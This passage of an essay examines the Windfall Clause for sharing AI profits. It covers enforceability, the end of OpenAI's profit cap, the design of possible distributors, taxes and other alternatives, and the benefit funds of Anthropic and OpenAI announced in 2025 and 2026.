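- The distributor could give something in return for the pledge, so that it is not a pure gift.
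- The contract could name specific performance as the main remedy, though judges dislike having their discretion limited.
- The firm could pay in a special class of shares. English courts order performance more readily when the injured party could not buy the same thing elsewhere.

The statement about remote speculation would be in tension with the Delaware argument. Directors may sign because a windfall is improbable, yet the distributor can recover damages only if it was probable enough for a court to value. A 1% chance might satisfy both tests, but a firm's lawyers could dispute that. The student concluded that no combination of these fixes would bind a well-advised firm that was determined to escape, but stressed that an experienced barrister should check the analysis.

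A companion article, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, warns that English courts tend to read duties of good faith narrowly, so the distributor could not rely on them to close unforeseen loopholes. It also warns that if many AI firms signed and urged each other to sign, the competition authority might treat this as an unlawful arrangement between competitors, which would make the pledges void. The article calls this unlikely but advises signatories not to promote the Clause loudly. Following that advice would make it hard to arrange an assurance contract that depends on every rival joining, or to earn public goodwill. A firm could avoid some of these problems by choosing another country's law to govern the contract.

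### What happened to OpenAI's cap

OpenAI once made a promise much like the Clause. It began as a nonprofit, and in March 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) announced that its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and that any returns beyond the caps would belong to the nonprofit. It negotiated each later investor's cap separately and expected those caps to be lower. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online note, chief executive Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". OpenAI also left itself some room to change the arrangement, writing in the 2019 announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

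In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would replace the capped structure with ordinary stock. Altman wrote to employees that caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) This is a strange reason to remove a limit on extreme returns, because the limit costs investors little if competition keeps returns modest. OpenAI's need for capital explains more of the decision. Altman also wrote that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions, and Fortune (2025) reported his view that the new structure would make it easier to raise money and buy other companies.

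According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit received 26% of the company in exchange, a stake worth about $130 billion when the terms took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also received a warrant that will bring it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". EconoTimes (2026) reported that by the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares were worth $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion.

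Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a fair exchange because OpenAI has disclosed neither the details of the old caps nor the number of shares the warrant could bring, as critics of the change pointed out in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps had let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI produced $1 trillion in returns, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, whereas a 26% stake brings it $260 billion. If OpenAI produced $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, compared with $2.6 trillion from the stake. Leaving the warrant aside, the nonprofit is better off in most futures but much worse off if returns are extreme, which is the case OpenAI designed the caps for.

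OpenAI's promise lasted six years and ended before anyone had earned a windfall. The nonprofit's board, which also controlled the company, unanimously approved the new terms, so OpenAI did not need a loophole or a lawsuit. The main outside check came from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions that they won before agreeing not to object. The California Attorney General's office (2025), in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, said these would ensure that charitable assets served their intended purpose. Under the Clause, a firm would have to negotiate with a separate distributor to change its pledge, and the distributor could refuse. But a distributor might also prefer $130 billion now to an uncertain claim on trillions later, and no contract can stop both parties from agreeing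 to change it.

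## Who would receive the money and who would decide

The distributor would have to hold the firm to its promise and then spend the money well. O'Keefe and colleagues largely left open how the money would be spent. They listed four criteria for a good distributor and outlined three bodies that might meet them, but said firms could combine these or create something else.

Effectiveness means doing the most good per dollar or, on a narrower reading, undoing the most harm that AI has caused. Accountability means stopping managers from steering money towards their own country or friends, through ordinary controls such as written reasons for decisions, a second signature on every payment and rewards for whistleblowers. Legitimacy means everyone should have some say in how money intended for everyone is spent, perhaps by electing managers or through international organisations. Firm buy-in means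 the arrangement must suit the companies, which might want publicity or some influence over the grants.

These criteria conflict. A dollar usually does the most good in the poorest countries, so a distributor concerned only with effectiveness might spend nothing in the United States or Germany, even on people who had lost their jobs to AI. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest guaranteeing every country a set amount each year, possibly in proportion to its population. This need not divert much money from poorer countries. In the 2060 example, a signatory owes $488 billion a year. If the distributor reserved half of that to divide by population, high-income countries, which have about a sixth of the world's people, would receive about $41 billion, or a twelfth of the total.

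The conflict between winning firms' support and ensuring accountability is harder to settle. The Clause is partly meant to reduce powerful actors' influence over who benefits from a windfall, but a firm that helps choose the grants keeps some of that influence.

### Three possible distributors

A panel of experts in fields such as public health, economics and psychology would run the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund and give grants only to projects with good evidence of high cost-effectiveness. Most of the safeguards aim to prevent one government from taking control of the fund. Managers would come from different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own country. The fund would also limit how much any country or project could receive.

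O'Keefe and colleagues also draw on the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's proposal that a charity's charter should give an outside party, called a contract plaintiff, the right to monitor the charity's managers and sue them for misusing its money. In the United States, usually only a state attorney general can bring such a suit, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. Manne's proposal would fill that gap, although somebody would still have to choose and pay the plaintiff.

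Some of the safeguards have drawbacks. Anonymous voting, for example, makes managers harder to bribe because the briber cannot check how they voted, but it also hides who approved a bad grant. The fund's main weakness is legitimacy, because in the 2060 example an unelected panel would hand out more than $1.3 billion a day.

The Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. Trustees could pay the money out or invest it for later, and beneficiaries could hold them to account under ordinary trust law. There might be several trusts in different countries, so the firm could stop paying any trust that a government had seized. The trust might also use its money to buy the firm or some of the firm's assets, perhaps with the consent of most living beneficiaries. O'Keefe and colleagues thought this option would appeal to firms because some of the pledged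 money would return to their shareholders.

The Windfall Trust's weakness is that it spreads the money thinly. Divided among 8 billion people, $488 billion comes to about $61 each a year. That is a month's income for someone living on $2 a day, but it would do little for an American who had lost a job. A firm earning 10% of gross world product in the same year would still owe only about $606 per person. If the trust abandoned equal shares, it could use the original $488 billion to give the poorest tenth of people about $610 each. O'Keefe and colleagues also left open how to run a trust with billions of beneficiaries and whether it would count as a charity.

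The Future of Life Institute presented the Windfall Trust as a fund in which everyone born on Earth would have a share, with the Clause as a possible source of money. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of a talk by Anna Yelizarova, *Windfall Trust*, the poorest would receive a basic income first, which would create a steadily rising minimum. Foresight's project notes list legal forms to investigate, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a waqf, a perpetual trust under Islamic law.

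The organisation now called the Windfall Trust works on policy instead. *Adrian Brown*, the IACC's conference profile of its chief executive, calls it a "nonprofit policy accelerator" that helps governments and communities prepare for AI's economic effects. The trust has also compiled an atlas of policies such as retraining and universal basic capital, according to *Windfall Policy Atlas*, a page from the Institute for the Future of Work. It probably grew out of the early project, which took its name and central idea from the 2020 sketch, since the two share a name and work on the same problem. But a firm that signed the Clause in 2026 would still need to find or create a distributor.

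The AI for Good Fund would use AI to pursue the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending hunger and extreme poverty. Specialist teams would each cover a field such as health or infrastructure. An oversight body would create, fund, merge and close these teams, and could release money only to them. Governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives might share the seats on that body.

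Governments have already agreed on the goals, which gives this fund some legitimacy without a worldwide vote. But a focus on AI could exclude better uses of the money that don't involve AI, such as mosquito nets to prevent malaria. O'Keefe and colleagues loosen the restriction by letting teams address the effects of AI, such as unemployment, without using AI themselves.

The money might also flow back to the firm, because the teams would need AI systems and the signatory might sell the best ones. The public might dislike this, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the firm could donate its AI and deduct the value from what it owes, but only if a team asks for it. They acknowledge that this is economically equivalent to a sale. If the firm deducted the list price, it could settle a large debt with services that cost it much less to provide.

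### Taxes and other alternatives

Governments could instead tax the windfall and spend it themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this has two large advantages, since democratic institutions often make more legitimate decisions than a private body does, and states have more power to make firms pay.

Their main reservation is that taxes mostly benefit the country that collects them. At the current federal rate of 21%, a profit of $5 trillion would bring the US government about $1.05 trillion, or roughly $3,100 for each of 340 million Americans. The Clause would raise less than half as much from the same profit, but people in every country could benefit. A distributor could also pass its money to national governments if they would spend it better.

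The other problem is passing the tax. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues did not think it politically feasible to tax an AI windfall and distribute the money globally. They also feared that a firm already earning windfall profits could defeat a new tax by lobbying. This fear is in tension with one of the reasons they give for firms to sign, which is that an angry public might otherwise tax or seize the profits. They acknowledge the tension in a note, and reply that it is hard to predict which side would win and that an early agreement could spare both sides the fight.

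O'Keefe and colleagues think a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax should replace the Clause if governments could agree on one, but a badly designed national tax should not. A contract could hardly define the difference in advance, so they propose letting a signatory petition an independent international body to decide whether a particular tax should replace all or part of its obligation. The firm would have a strong incentive to petition, since it must pay the tax anyway and can only gain by escaping the Clause. The body would therefore need at least as much protection from the firm's influence as the distributor does.

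*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes the Clause as a middle way between philanthropy, which can be inconsistent, and taxation, which might not be enough if one firm captured most of the profits. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who helped write the original Clause, contributed to the paper.

Another alternative is public ownership, in which a government or nonprofit would buy shares in AI companies and give everyone dividends and votes that they could not sell. Unlike the Clause, this would share control as well as money, and it would take effect at once, so firms would get used to it before the sums became large. O'Keefe and colleagues object that buying meaningful stakes would be extremely expensive, and in Alphabet's case impossible because of its corporate structure. Directors could also block the purchase with a "poison pill", a defence that commonly stops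 a buyer from acquiring more than 10% to 15% of a company. A government could override these obstacles, but it would face fierce political opposition and, in the United States, might have to compensate the company. Most of these objections would not apply if a company gave up the shares voluntarily.

A universal basic income would give everyone regular cash payments. O'Keefe and colleagues like its simplicity and accept that cash helps poor people a great deal, but they would not spend the whole windfall this way. They cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash. Paying individuals also tends to leave shared goods underfunded, and paying everyone means the money cannot be concentrated on people whom AI has harmed.

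Antitrust law could break up a dominant AI company only in some circumstances. American law allows a monopoly that was not gained through anticompetitive conduct, and O'Keefe and colleagues think AI might produce such a monopoly. They suggest that the Clause could make regulation easier by leaving the monopolist with less money to spend on politics. But it could also make regulation less popular, because citizens who shared in the monopoly's profits would have to weigh the benefits of more competition against smaller windfall payments.

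### Profits without control

The Clause would share the profits from advanced AI but leave private companies in control of it. It would therefore do little to satisfy someone who objects to a few executives deciding how to develop and use such a powerful technology. Even if a firm paid in shares, O'Keefe and colleagues would give the distributor non-voting ones, to avoid the legal problems that come with a large voting stake.

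They sympathise with the objection but do not try to answer it. They say that who should control advanced AI is a harder question, and argue for the more modest claim that its benefits should be shared widely. But they insist that private companies should not have the final say over who receives the money.

Sharing profits is hard to separate from governance, though a proposal about profits can reasonably leave governance for later. A company's directors influence how much profit it reports and whether it signs the pledge. They can also renegotiate a promise later, as OpenAI's did with its profit cap. Seger and colleagues treat sharing profits and sharing governance as separate goals, but they give governance the main role because decisions about profits involve trade-offs that the people affected should help to settle.

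### What companies and governments have proposed since

In *Investing in the public benefit*, published on 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced that, subject to stockholder approval, it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund without waiting for a windfall. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to "specific populations", and its possible concerns include workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

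Eight days later, Anthropic filed the documents for its stock market listing. By then it had contributed 846,840,960 shares, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the announcement with the filing. Token Runner found no mention of a stockholder vote in the filing. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). At that price, the fund's shares are worth about $70 billion. Under the Clause, Anthropic would owe nothing, because it has been losing money.

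The fund's stake can also grow. Anthropic's board may add up to 2% of the company's shares each time the price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the listing price. The first milestone is $124.50, and the price must close above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. If the price rose about 26-fold, the board could make eight additions and bring the fund's stake to nearly a fifth of the company. The Clause's top rates are similar, since a firm earning 10% of gross world product would owe about 18% of its profits. But the Clause would require the firm to pay, whereas Anthropic's board can refuse every addition.

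The company has not yet given the original 5% away either. It owns the fund outright, so the shares don't count as outstanding in its accounts while the fund holds them. The board decides who gets money and when until it approves a governance structure for the fund. Anthropic has promised to publish more about that structure.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and the co-founders hold 50.1% of that vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the Trust's trustees as "financially disinterested", which should make the board less inclined to favour shareholders over the fund's beneficiaries. Zinner reports that existing trustees appoint new ones, so the people the fund is supposed to help have no vote at any stage.

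The fund's legal form gives the board more freedom. Anthropic chose a limited liability company, which can pay individuals in ways that a charity cannot. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) explain in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that such a company also has to disclose less than a charitable foundation and has no minimum spending requirement. A foundation with a $70 billion endowment would have to distribute at least 5% of it, or about $3.5 billion, each year. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future".

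Anthropic also says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. Most of that comes from earlier promises. The co-founders pledged to donate 80% of their holdings, and the company matches shares that employees pledge. The new fund adds only 5 percentage points.

OpenAI's main contribution is the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health and to AI resilience, or protecting society from the risks of AI. Pollard and Grantham-Philips report a $1 billion commitment in 2026, as the Foundation expanded its grant-making. That is less than 1% of the value of its shares at the end of 2025. In April, OpenAI also proposed a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly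 to people, whether or not they owned shares. The fund resembles the public ownership that O'Keefe and colleagues thought too expensive, but OpenAI proposed it as a policy and has not promised to pay for it.

Politicians have also shown interest. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's Sam Altman had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss giving the public a stake in AI companies through a wealth fund. President Donald Trump planned to talk to AI executives about "giving back". In July, Trump said the companies would make "a contribution to the people of our country" but declined to say what form it would take (Chow, 2026). A contribution to Americans would leave out the people in other countries whom the Clause was meant to reach.

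| Plan | What triggers payment | Amount promised | Who decides how to spend it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Profits above 0.1% of gross world product, with large payments only above 1% | 1% to 50% of the profits in each bracket | The distributor | The distributor, in court |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | A decision by Anthropic's board | 5% of shares, already set aside, with optional additions | Anthropic's board, for now | No outside recipient has a claim |
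| OpenAI Foundation | A decision by the Foundation's board | $25 billion to start with, including $1 billion in 2026, from a 26% stake | The Foundation's board | State attorneys general |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund proposal | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Nobody yet |
| US government's "contribution" | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Nobody yet |
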